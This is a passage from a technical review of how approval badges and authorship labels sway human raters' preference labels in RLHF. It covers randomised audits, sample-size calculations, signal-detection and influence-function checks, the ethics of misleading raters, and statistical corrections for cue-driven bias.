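Two experiments with real raters come closer to testing the whole path from what raters see on screen to the reward model, though neither used an endorsement cue. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between clips of a simulated self-driving car, one fast and one more cautious. Beforehand, some watched the car drive well and others watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often (p = 0.015, a small effect), although both groups compared the same clips.

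A rater's belief about where an output comes from can therefore change a preference label. The evidence is thin, though. The analysis kept only 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Acting on the belief was also fairly sensible, since a clumsy car is safer on the cautious route. To study how mistaken beliefs affect a trained system, Dandekar and colleagues switched to computer-generated labels in a simple grid world. The system generally performed best when the simulated rater had correct beliefs about its abilities.

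*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how a cue affects both human labels and the reward functions learned from them. Participants compared two routes for a delivery vehicle in a grid-world game. Some also saw a number for each route, either the points it had earned or how far it fell short of the best possible play. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices shifted towards the route with the better one (p < 0.01). At almost every dataset size, reward functions learned from these choices led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the choices of people who saw no number.

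Adding accurate information about quality to the rating screen thus changed both the labels and what a system learned from them, and it helped. But labels can change as intended without a matching improvement in the learned reward function. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained people to judge routes by points earned. Their choices changed as intended, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

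| Step | What experiments show | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The cue changes the label | Authorship labels change which of two texts people and AI models prefer | That an approval badge does so while raters give preference labels |
| The changed labels alter the learned reward | Numbers on the screen did this in a grid-world game, and simulated errors did it for text | That labels changed by an endorsement do it for text |
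| The reward model ties the cue to a style | Reward models learn formatting biases from small numbers of consistent labels | That endorsed texts share a style distinct enough to learn |
| Further training enlarges the bias | Chatbots trained with biased reward models wrote more lists and bold text | That a bias from endorsements grows in the same way |

The third step is the least certain for approval badges. Human-written text often has a recognisable style, but reviewer-approved answers may have little in common except being acceptable. In that case, most of the badge's influence would remain noise or would even help the reward model. The risk is greater if the reviewers share a preference, such as for long or cautious answers, because the badge then appears on answers that fit this preference in thousands of pairs, and every rater who defers to it adds another label favouring them.

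## Detecting deference in preference data

Deference to approval badges can increase both how often raters agree with each other and how well the reward model predicts labels held out from training. Unfortunately, a developer who suspects that badges are swaying its raters will probably look first at these two measures, which it already has.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Suppose two answers are equally good, so raters who see no badge split evenly and any two of them agree half the time. A badge with a cue weight of 0.69 would lead each rater to choose the badged answer 67% of the time. Two raters would then agree 56% of the time, although neither would know more about the answers.

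If the badge always appears on the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model that simply prefers longer answers will match 67% of the held-out labels, provided that raters gave those labels under the same badge. A model with no preference for length will match 50%, so a developer who keeps whichever model does better on the held-out set will keep the biased one. Labels from the same raters can't expose a bias that those raters share, a problem that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also raises for biases caused by working conditions.

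The tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows how large both effects can be. The five workers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided and 38% when the interface had already highlighted the tags. Scored against the workers' majority choices, GPT-4's average F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.47 with unaided workers and 0.79 with workers who had seen its written suggestions, even though its tags were the same both times. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports a similar change among expert annotators, whose labels were 43.9% similar to a model's when they worked alone and 71.5% similar once they saw its suggestions.

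Higher agreement doesn't prove deference. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, suggestions raised both agreement and accuracy. To tell whether a cue helped raters or led them to the same mistake, a developer needs to know what they would have chosen without it.

### A randomised audit

The most reliable way to find out is to show the same pairs with different badges to comparable raters.

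1. *Choose the pairs.* Most should be a random sample of what raters normally see. The rest need a known better answer. Researchers could make these by planting a wrong legal deadline in one of two rental-deposit answers.
2. *Collect real approvals.* Reviewers read each ordinary pair and choose an answer, so the developer knows where a true badge belongs.
3. *Randomise the badge.* For each rater and pair, the software shows no badge, a true badge or a false one. On ordinary pairs, a false badge goes on the answer the reviewer rejected. On pairs with a known better answer, it goes on the worse one. The software also randomises which answer is on the left, and no rater sees a pair twice.
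4. *Collect the labels.* Raters work under their normal instructions and pay, and the software records how long each choice takes.
5. *Fit a model* that separates the effects of the pair, the badge and the rater.

For rater *j* and pair *i*, a suitable model is

log-odds of choosing A = dᵢ + γⱼ·(c(A) − c(B)) + πⱼ·s

Here dᵢ is the item effect, which is how strongly raters would prefer A with no badge. Rater *j* has cue weight γⱼ, and the model assumes that these weights vary around an average, γ. The last term allows for raters who tend to choose one side of the screen, with *s* equal to 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Because the software assigns badges at random, they don't systematically go to better answers, so the model can separate the badge's effect from the answer's merits.

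Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, fitted this kind of model to crowdsourced comparisons. The model combines a ranking that most raters share, each rater's departures from it, and a separate position bias for each rater. They describe careless workers who always click the same side, and tired ones who do so only when a pair is confusing. Raters might likewise follow a badge every time, or only when a pair is confusing.

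The average cue weight is much easier to estimate than any one rater's. If a rater judges 20 evenly matched pairs with a badge on one answer, the margin of error on that rater's cue weight is about ±0.9, so the audit couldn't distinguish 0.69 from zero. With 100 pairs, the margin is about ±0.4. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that 1,396 people who had rated AI responses differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but with a median of six conversations each, the estimates for individuals were poor. Asking raters what sways them is no substitute, because people's stated priorities in their study were a weak guide to the concrete features they rewarded.

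The developer also has to decide how many badges should be false. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), a study of how people use AI predictions, reversed the prediction on only eight trials because participants might have lost trust in the AI if they saw too many obvious mistakes. If an audit uses equal numbers of true and false badges, the badge will point to the better answer about half the time. Raters who notice will start to ignore it, and the audit will underestimate how much they normally defer. Making only a fifth of the badges false would keep the badges closer to their usual reliability, but the developer would need about 625 badged labels to match the precision of 400 split evenly.

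### How many labels an audit needs

The table gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a cue's effect at the 5% significance level, if the answers in each pair are evenly matched and the labels are independent. The first comparison is between a badge on answer A and a badge on answer B, and the second is between a badge on A and no badge.

| Cue weight γ | Swing when the badge moves from B to A | Labels per arm | Change from no badge to a badge on A | Labels per arm |
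|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing) | 33 points | about 30 | 17 points | about 135 |
| 0.28 (Haverals and Martin, people) | 14 points | about 200 | 7 points | about 800 |
| 0.24 (second readers of mammograms) | 12 points | about 270 | 6 points | about 1,100 |
| 0.06 (illustrative) | 3 points | about 4,400 | 1.5 points | about 17,400 |

Moving the badge doubles the difference between the arms, which cuts the number of labels required by roughly three-quarters. A developer who only wants the average cue weight could therefore leave out the arm with no badge, but that arm is needed to tell whether the badge makes raters read less carefully.

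An even simpler test is to put the badge on a randomly chosen answer, which should win half of the time if there is no deference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that it takes about 2.63/δ² judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting a preference that differs from 50% by δ. A 14-point swing puts the badged answer 7 points above 50%, so δ is 0.07 and the test needs about 540 labels in total. A 3-point swing needs about 11,700.

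Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. That is too few for most cues, because an estimate from 50 labels has a margin of error of about 14 points. Lee also warns that inconclusive comparisons often reflect too few judgments rather than a true tie. Similarly, if an audit with 200 labels per arm finds no effect, a large effect is unlikely, but the audit could easily have missed a 3-point swing.

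Most audits will need more labels than the table lists, because labels from the same rater tend to be similar. The earlier formula for the effective number of raters applies to these labels too. If each rater gave 20 labels in a single arm with a correlation of 0.05, an arm that needed 200 independent labels would need about 390. Showing every rater all the conditions removes some of the need for extra labels, since a rater's fixed habits then affect each condition equally. But raters also differ in how strongly they respond to the badge, and the only way to average out those differences is to recruit more raters.

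Collecting many labels on the same pairs similarly reduces how much information each label adds, even when the raters are AI models. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages affect models' judgments, analysed 8,387 scores on 63 items. The correlation between scores on the same item was only 0.066, but with about 133 scores per item, the full set held about as much information as 870 independent scores. A developer with a fixed budget will therefore generally learn more by labelling new pairs than by adding labels to old ones.

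### Lost discrimination or a shifted threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, offers a way to tell reduced scrutiny from a constant bonus when the better answer in each pair is known.

Let the hit rate, H, be how often raters choose the badged answer when it is better, and the false-alarm rate, F, how often they choose it when it is worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

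d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½·(Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F))

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ measures discrimination, or how well raters tell good badged answers from bad ones. *c* is the threshold for choosing the badged answer, and a negative value means raters favour it.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, in which the badge adds 1 to the log-odds and may also halve raters' scrutiny. In the first row, the "badged" answer is one the researchers picked at random but did not mark.

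| Effect of the badge | H | F | Discrimination d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 88% | 12% | 2.36 | 0 |
| Constant bonus | 95% | 27% | 2.29 | −0.53 |
| Bonus and half the scrutiny | 88% | 50% | 1.18 | −0.59 |

The bonus alone moves the threshold and lowers discrimination only slightly. This slight fall occurs because signal detection theory uses a bell curve where the Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function. When the badge also reduces scrutiny, discrimination halves. A developer looking only at the threshold would see almost no difference between the two cases.

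With few test pairs, a rater may never choose the badged answer when it is worse. The false-alarm rate is then 0, and Φ⁻¹(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of pairs, so zero false alarms in 10 pairs becomes a rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

Lost discrimination is more worrying than a shifted threshold, which can be sensible if the reviewers are usually right. Raters who discriminate less well contribute less information of their own. Lost discrimination is also harder to detect, because it is an interaction between the badge and answer quality. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design, estimates that interactions need about four times the sample that simple effects do.

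Pooling data from all raters can also mislead. If a third of them always followed the badge and the rest ignored it, everyone's scrutiny would appear to have fallen by about 30%. With enough pairs, even imprecise individual estimates should reveal which raters always follow the badge.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to people receiving advice from AI. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a *c* of about +0.6, which means they were reluctant to take either.

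That reluctance may be compatible with the studies in which people followed visible opinions too readily. Berger and colleagues measured whether people abandoned an initial judgment of their own, and a rater who sees a badge from the start may not have formed one. An audit should therefore show the badge when raters would normally see it. If they chose blind first and saw the badge afterwards, the audit could underestimate deference.

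### What response times add

If a badge makes raters skim, they should decide faster when they see one, and their discrimination should fall. Researchers can learn more from response times by fitting a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence accumulating until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. *A race to belief* (2025) uses such a model to study how students choose between AI and human informants, and sets out three ways a preference could arise. People could start closer to one boundary, which resembles a constant bonus. They could need less evidence before deciding, which resembles skimming. Or they could accumulate evidence faster for the option they favour, which resembles biased reading.

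Experiments on social influence have found more than one of these processes. According to *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias*, other people's choices mainly shifted the starting point of decisions. In *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children*, younger children's starting points shifted towards the advice they received, while advice changed the rate at which 12- to 14-year-olds accumulated evidence. But both studies used simple perceptual decisions. A rater comparing two long answers may reread one, check a fact or take a break, so the model may fit preference labels badly.

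### Checking labels a developer already has

A developer can't randomise badges on labels it has already collected, and may not know which badges raters saw. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets often include timestamps, identify the rater less reliably, and frequently lack detailed records of how tasks were assigned to raters. An interface log would need to record what was on the screen before the rater chose, not just what the developer knew about each answer.

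Even with a perfect log, researchers can't distinguish deference from agreement. Suppose reviewers pick the better answer 80% of the time and raters do so 70% of the time, with independent errors. Raters will then choose the approved answer in 62% of pairs even if they never see the badge. An analysis that assumes they would choose it 50% of the time without deference would wrongly attribute the extra 12 points to deference.

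Interface changes can provide a better comparison. If reviewers were already recording approvals before raters could see the badge, the developer can check whether raters chose approved answers more often after it appeared. But a new interface often arrives with new instructions or a new model. It helps if some raters kept the old screen for a while, because the other changes should affect both groups. The groups still need to be similar in other respects. The comparison of screening centres was weak on this point because the centres chose whether to blind their second readers.

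Blind re-rating is slower but gives clearer evidence. The developer removes the badges from a sample of old pairs and gives the pairs to new raters. Many labels will change simply because people disagree about close pairs, so the sign of deference is a fall in the approved answers' overall win rate, not the number of changed labels. The sample must include pairs in which the approved answer lost. Otherwise the win rate starts at 100% and will almost certainly fall, even if nobody deferred. The new raters may also have different standards from the old ones. Showing the badge to a random half of the new raters would solve this problem by making the check a small randomised audit.

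### Influence functions

Blind re-rating covers only a sample. Influence functions can search an entire dataset for labels that seem to have harmed the reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how giving one training label slightly more weight would change the reward model's loss on a small, trusted validation set:

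influence of label i = −∇L(validation)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(label i)

The two gradients (∇) describe how the validation loss and the label's loss respond to small changes in the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. It is used to convert extra weight on the label into a change in those parameters. A positive result means more weight on the label would raise the validation loss, so the label is suspect.

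The exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate H⁻¹ and compress each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours and the remaining calculation took about a minute and a half.

The method was tested on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with either 6.56% of the labels reversed to favour longer responses or 4.17% reversed to favour sycophantic ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen reversed label a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen intact one. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that score each label and 0.5 for guessing.

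The researchers then searched the original data for labels that might reflect a bias towards length. People who rechecked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is useful for deciding which labels to recheck, but deleting everything it flagged would remove many good labels.

To look for deference, a developer would need a validation set that raters had labelled blind. The set can be small (50 comparisons were enough in the length experiment), but it must resemble the training data. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers used comparisons from a different dataset. The set also works better when it targets a particular bias, as in the length experiment, which used pairs whose better response was concise. If a developer doesn't know what approved answers have in common, they could choose pairs in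 which blind raters rejected the answer that had carried the badge.

Influence functions could still miss much of the effect, because they can find a cue-driven label only if it makes the reward model perform worse on the validation set. If approved answers share no recognisable style, a label changed by an approval badge looks like any other judgment between two answers of similar quality.

### Consistency and rater-state checks

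Another check is whether raters give the same judgment twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the responses used in RLHF don't reflect a real preference. One annotator in their data rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, but 0 to a rewording of essentially the same request.

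The researchers measured each annotator's inconsistency by dividing the variation in their harm ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variation expected in a random selection of their ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13 points. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

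The 18.6% figure needs some caution, partly because it may combine two results. The simulation drew five annotators at a time, and the paper's appendix lists 17 reversals using only the more consistent annotators and 11 using only the less consistent ones. If the 18.6% includes both, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed only about 11%. The measure treats varied ratings within a theme as inconsistency, although some privacy questions are more harmful than others. The annotators also rated single prompts rather than choosing between two answers.

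The larger problem with endorsement cues is that deference can look like consistency. A rater who always picks the badged answer will make the same choice if shown the same pair and badge a week later. A developer who removed inconsistent raters could therefore increase the share of labels based on the badge.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. Removing the badge or moving it to the other answer when a pair returns would make this check much more useful. If the badge moved each time, 500 repeats could be enough to detect a 14-point swing, although raters who remembered their first choice might stick to it.

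The audit framework in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* starts with the trained model rather than the preference data. Its hypothesis is that raters working under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. The proposed test gives models 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It measures features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how often it suggests outside help. If the hypothesis is right, the supportive style should be strongest on the distressing prompts and near its baseline on neutral ones. The framework has no results yet, and its planned pilot would test only whether the measurements work, not whether raters' strain caused the style.

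This audit could easily miss an approval badge, because there is no reason to expect a badge to produce emotional language. But predicting where a bias should appear is useful. For example, if only coding answers went through a review stage, any style that reviewers favour should have increased mainly in the model's coding answers. The developer would need to know what that style was and rule out that it simply improves the code.

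### Misleading raters for an audit

False approval badges deceive raters at work. Volunteers in an experiment can usually leave, but raters who depend on the income may not feel free to refuse, and the company running the audit may also decide whether they keep their jobs. False badges are useful because they show directly what happens when an approval is wrong, but a developer should use as few as the sample-size calculation allows.

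Some audits can avoid showing raters false endorsements. If five reviewers each pick the better answer 80% of the time and make independent errors, at least one will pick the worse answer in about two-thirds of pairs. The software can then truthfully mark that answer "approved by a reviewer". This is still misleading, because raters don't learn that most reviewers disagreed. It also works badly for answers with obvious faults. These are the best test of whether raters are still reading, but reviewers would rarely approve them. *Deciding Fast and Slow* includes another statement that was true but misleading. Participants heard that an AI was 85% accurate. That was its accuracy on training examples the researchers had picked, but it was right on only 66.5% of the test set.

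Developers can also warn raters that some tasks are tests and may contain inaccurate information, without saying which. This might make raters more sceptical of badges, but if the same notice applies to their ordinary work, the audit still measures how they normally behave.

After the audit, the developer should tell raters which badges were false and why it used them, correct any planted errors, and let raters withdraw their audit data. It makes sense to wait until everyone has finished, since raters who share a chat room could warn each other. Nobody should lose pay or standing for following a false badge. Estimates for individuals are usually too imprecise to justify a penalty, and raters who expect one would have another reason to guess what the auditor wants. Debriefing may make raters less willing to trust genuine approvals, which is a problem if the developer relies on those approvals.

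*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calls for ethical review of experiments that would put raters under stress, because the stress could retraumatise them. A false badge on an answer about rental deposits is far less harmful. But a company that is both employer and experimenter isn't well placed to judge whether its own deception is justified, so an outside review would be sensible here too.

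## Preventing and correcting cue-driven labels

An audit measures how much a badge sways raters but does not change their labels. To get better labels, a developer can hide the badge while raters choose, or correct for its effect afterwards. Hiding the badge is simpler and relies on fewer assumptions.

### Hiding the cue

Blind rating requires hiding the words "approved by a reviewer" and any other cue that can have the same effect, such as a highlighted earlier choice, a vote tally or a comment in the raters' chat room. This is hardest in a review stage, because the second worker's job is to check the first worker's choice. The developer can replace the review with a second blind rating and send only the disagreements to a third person. If the first worker is right 70% of the time and the second 80%, with independent errors, they will disagree on 38% of pairs. Resolving these disagreements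 takes a lot of extra work, but a reviewer who can see the first choice disagrees less often partly because they accept some of the first worker's mistakes.

Hiding an approval also withholds the reviewer's opinion, which the developer can add back as a separate vote. Hiding who wrote an answer is a harder problem, because raters sometimes need that information. If an answer about the rental deposit begins "In my fifteen years as a housing lawyer", a blind rater can't tell whether a housing lawyer wrote it or a chatbot made it up. One solution is to tell raters the same true thing about both answers, as NVIDIA did when it told annotators that both responses came from AI.

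An experiment on political tweets helps to separate useful context from cues that are better hidden. In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether the people who wrote 562 tweets supported Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. Workers saw each tweet alone or with one of five kinds of extra information. Classifiers trained on the labels reached an average F1 of 0.61 when workers saw only the tweet, 0.70 when they also saw the writer's two previous political tweets, and 0.68 when they also saw the writer's party registration.

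Both kinds of context helped, but party registration also led workers to see support for a candidate where the tweet expressed none. The researchers inspected 90 tweets whose labels differed between contexts and found that workers who knew the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text. Workers have to read and interpret earlier tweets, whereas a party name, like a badge, suggests an answer immediately. A developer could therefore show raters a housing lawyer's notes on the legal deadlines but hide which answer the lawyer chose.

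### Guessing the author from style

Raters who don't know who wrote a text may still guess. Zhu and colleagues asked some workers to guess which text was human before choosing the one they preferred, and the guesses and preferences appeared to be related (p < .00001). Workers may have favoured the text they thought was human, or assumed that the text they liked better was the human one.

The developer shouldn't ask raters about authorship before they choose, since the question makes all of them think about it. Giving both answers the same formatting removes some clues about who wrote them, and leaving human-written answers out of the comparisons removes the difference between human and AI authorship. Without these steps, hiding the authorship label may achieve little, because annotators in some datasets recognised human writing almost every time.

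A rater's guess is also harder to correct for than a badge, because no interface log records it. The developer could ask raters for their guesses after they choose, but their preferences may have influenced those guesses by then.

### Recording a judgment before revealing the cue

Some project teams want raters to see a reviewer's opinion eventually, perhaps so that they can learn from it or catch their own mistakes. In that case, the software can save the rater's choice and confidence rating before revealing the reviewer's approval. If the rater then changes their mind, the software should save the second choice as a new label and not overwrite the first.

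The rater's first, blind label should go into the training data rather than the revised one, because people aren't very good at deciding when to revise. Suppose raters who are right 70% of the time get advice from a reviewer who is right 80% of the time. If they took it as selectively as people took an AI's advice in Berger and colleagues' datasets, their revised labels would be right about 75% of the time. The developer would do better to combine the blind label and the reviewer's vote than to leave that to the rater.

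Revealing the approval after each pair can also affect later pairs. A rater who learns that the reviewer usually approves longer answers may start choosing them before seeing any badge. Withholding the approvals until the end of a batch would limit this. Raters who expect a second chance may also make the first choice carelessly, so the developer should base their pay and feedback on the first choice.

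### Fitting the cue and then removing it

If raters have already seen badges, the developer can estimate the badges' effect and leave it out of the reward model's scores. This requires a record of which answer carried the badge in each comparison. Training then fits the cue weight γ together with the scores, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the extra term γ·(c(A) − c(B)), where *c* is 1 for an answer with the badge and 0 for one without. Suppose raters choose a badged answer 67% of the time over an equally good rival. Without the extra term, the model can fit this rate only by giving the badged answer a score about 0.7 higher. With the term, γ can account for the difference and the two answers can have equal scores. When the finished model scores new outputs, the developer sets *c* to zero. Developers who use DPO can add the same term to its loss, which also uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

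*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected for answer length in much the same way. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and it tends to favour longer answers. The researchers fitted the log-odds of winning as the sum of three terms, which represent the two models, the difference in answer length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

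Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was prompted to be concise or verbose. Afterwards, it varied from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = .07).

This kind of correction can go too far when the unwanted feature is correlated with quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the win rates with human judgments. Human raters preferred a set of concise answers 10.8% of the time. The benchmark gave these answers a win rate of 16.0% before the length correction and 35.2% after it. Human raters preferred answers prompted to be of higher quality 66.7% of the time, and the correction lowered the benchmark's win rate for them from 70.2% to 49.4%. In both cases,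 the correction moved the benchmark further from human preferences.

A badge is easier to correct for than length because the software can move it between two answers without changing their wording, but the developer has to set the software up to do this.

### When the cue always follows human-written text

Suppose a developer always labels human-written answers as human-written. In the rephrasing task, workers who saw true labels preferred the human text by 0.61 in log-odds. This could mean that γ is 0.61 and the texts are equal in quality, that γ is zero and the human text is better by 0.61, or any other combination that adds up to 0.61. If the reward model can recognise human writing, the preference labels can't distinguish between these combinations, and collecting more of them in the same way won't help.

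The swapped labels resolve the ambiguity because, under the model, both sets of choices fit only if γ is about 0.69 and the human text is slightly worse, by 0.08.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, would lead training to settle on one combination of weights, but not necessarily the right one. Dubois and colleagues put a weak penalty on the length term so that, in ambiguous cases, the effect counted towards the model's quality rather than length. This stops developers from raising their model's score by shortening the answers it does badly on. The same penalty on a badge term would tend to leave the badge's bias in the scores.

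A developer needs to randomize only a small share of the source labels. If a developer collected 20,000 comparisons between human and AI text and swapped the source labels on 1,000 of them, γ would have a margin of error of about ±0.07, assuming rates like those in the rephrasing task. With 200 swaps, the margin would be ±0.15. Hiding the source labels on 1,000 pairs instead avoids misleading raters, but the margin is ±0.13 and raters may guess the sources. These margins assume independent preference labels, so the real margins would be wider. The 1,000 comparisons can stay in the training data if the developer logs what raters saw.

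### Checking the correction on published data

The earlier check on the rephrasing and summary tasks extends to all five sets of label-swap results. It removes the γ estimated from the groups that saw labels, then predicts how often raters without labels will choose the human text.

| Raters and task | True labels | Swapped labels | Predicted without labels | Observed without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
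| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 64.8% | 31.6% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 60.8% | 23.5% | 40.8% | 45.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 63.7% | 31.6% | 47.4% | 48.9% |
| Haverals and Martin, people | 52.2% | 38.5% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| Haverals and Martin, AI models | 70.2% | 35.9% | 53.5% | 50.6% |

Four of the five predictions are within sampling error. If the judgments are independent, that error is about 3 points for the first three rows and 4 for the others. The result for people in Haverals and Martin's experiment is the most reassuring, because those who saw no labels also saw no mention of AI.

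The prediction for summaries is 4.2 points too low, probably because workers in the comparison group had just guessed which summary was human, and 57% of them were right. If a guess influenced them as much as a label, 57% would have chosen like workers who saw true labels and 43% like workers who saw swapped ones. The expected share would then be 44.7%, close to the observed 45.0%. On the other two tasks, workers guessed at chance level, so the same calculation barely changes the predictions (48.2% and 47.6%).

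The evidence for this explanation comes from a single task, and a guess about authorship probably has less influence than an explicit label. If this explanation is right, the error is mainly in the benchmark, and workers who had never thought about authorship would have chosen the human summaries less than 45% of the time.

The test is also easier to pass than it looks. A simple average of the percentages for true and swapped labels predicts 48.2%, 42.2% and 47.7% for the first three tasks, which is at least as accurate. The data therefore support the idea that swapping labels cancels their effect, but they don't show that the effect is constant in log-odds or that a reward model trained with the extra term would rank individual texts correctly.

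### Trust bias in search clicks

The correction assumes that a badge adds a fixed bonus. If the badge also makes raters read less carefully, subtracting a constant removes the bonus, but the corrected labels still understate differences in quality. Researchers who train search engines on clicks have dealt with a similar problem. Users trust the search engine, so they click on irrelevant results more often when those results are near the top.

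Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, describe this trust bias with a straight line:

chance of a click = α × chance that the result is relevant + β

Both α and β depend on the result's position. In one simulation by Vardasbi and colleagues, users click on 98% of relevant results in the top position and 65% of irrelevant ones, so β is 0.65 and α is the difference, 0.33. The older method, inverse propensity scoring, multiplies each click by a weight. They prove that no choice of weights can correct for trust bias in general, because an irrelevant result still gets credit for its mistaken clicks. Their affine correction subtracts β and then divides by α, so a top result that users click on 65% of the time scores 0, and one they click on 98% of the time scores 1.

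The same arithmetic works when a badge makes raters check answers less carefully. In an earlier example, raters chose the badged answer 88% of the time when it was better and 50% of the time when it was worse. If badged answers win 69% of their comparisons overall, the share of pairs in which the badged answer is better is (0.69 − 0.50) / (0.88 − 0.50) = 0.5, or half. To measure the two rates, the developer needs pairs in which the better answer is already known, and has to assume that the same rates apply to ordinary pairs.

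Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise. In this example, the developer needs more than three times as many labels to match the precision it would get with blind raters. If raters always followed the badge, the two rates would be the same and the formula would divide by zero. No correction would work in that case, because the raters would have made no judgments of their own.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested their affine correction on simulated clicks that followed the model it corrects for. With real users, developers have to estimate α and β, and *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that inaccurate estimates leave the correction biased. Borrowing a cue weight from another project carries the same risk. A developer that subtracted 0.69 when its own raters' cue weight was 0.28 would replace a 0.28 bonus for badged styles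 with a 0.41 penalty.

### Learning how each context distorts labels

Joseph and colleagues' ConStance model does not require the true labels in advance. They assume that every tweet has a true label, that the context shown to workers may distort it, and that each worker may distort it further. They represent each distortion as a table of probabilities, such as the chance that a neutral author looks like a Trump supporter when workers can see the author's party registration. The model alternates between estimating the true labels and re-estimating the tables, while training a classifier on the result.

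The classifier's average F1 was 0.77 on 318 authors whose views the researchers had established separately, compared with 0.71 for the best classifier trained on majority votes. Much of the gain came from modelling the workers, since a version that ignored which context they had seen still reached 0.75.

For preference labels, the three contexts would be "badge on A", "badge on B" and "no badge", and the method would need judgments of the same pairs in more than one of them. It also assumes that the errors in each context depend only on the true label. A badge probably breaks this assumption, because it should change more choices between two similar answers than between a good answer and a terrible one. If every context shared a bias, the model's estimates of the true labels would include that bias, so at least some of the labels should be blind.

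Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, used this kind of reference for a different bias. Workers rated short texts on five criteria, either separately or all at once. The researchers treated the separate ratings as less biased and found that modelling how the criteria influenced each other gave more accurate estimates of quality.

### Giving suspicious labels less weight

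A developer with no record of the badges might ask an AI judge to find the labels they influenced. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a judge in this way for cognitive biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. The judge sees the prompt, both responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a bias. The label's weight is then

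β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which a label gets half weight and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls around it. On their larger dataset, *k* was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with a *D* of 0.2 therefore keeps almost its full weight, while one with a *D* of 0.6 has almost none. During training, β multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores.

The researchers used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, BRU (205 questions) and CogBias (about 29,000). Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one, then trained a reward model and used it to train a language model.

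| CogBias labels, biased to correct | Correct answers, same weight for every label | Correct answers, weights from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

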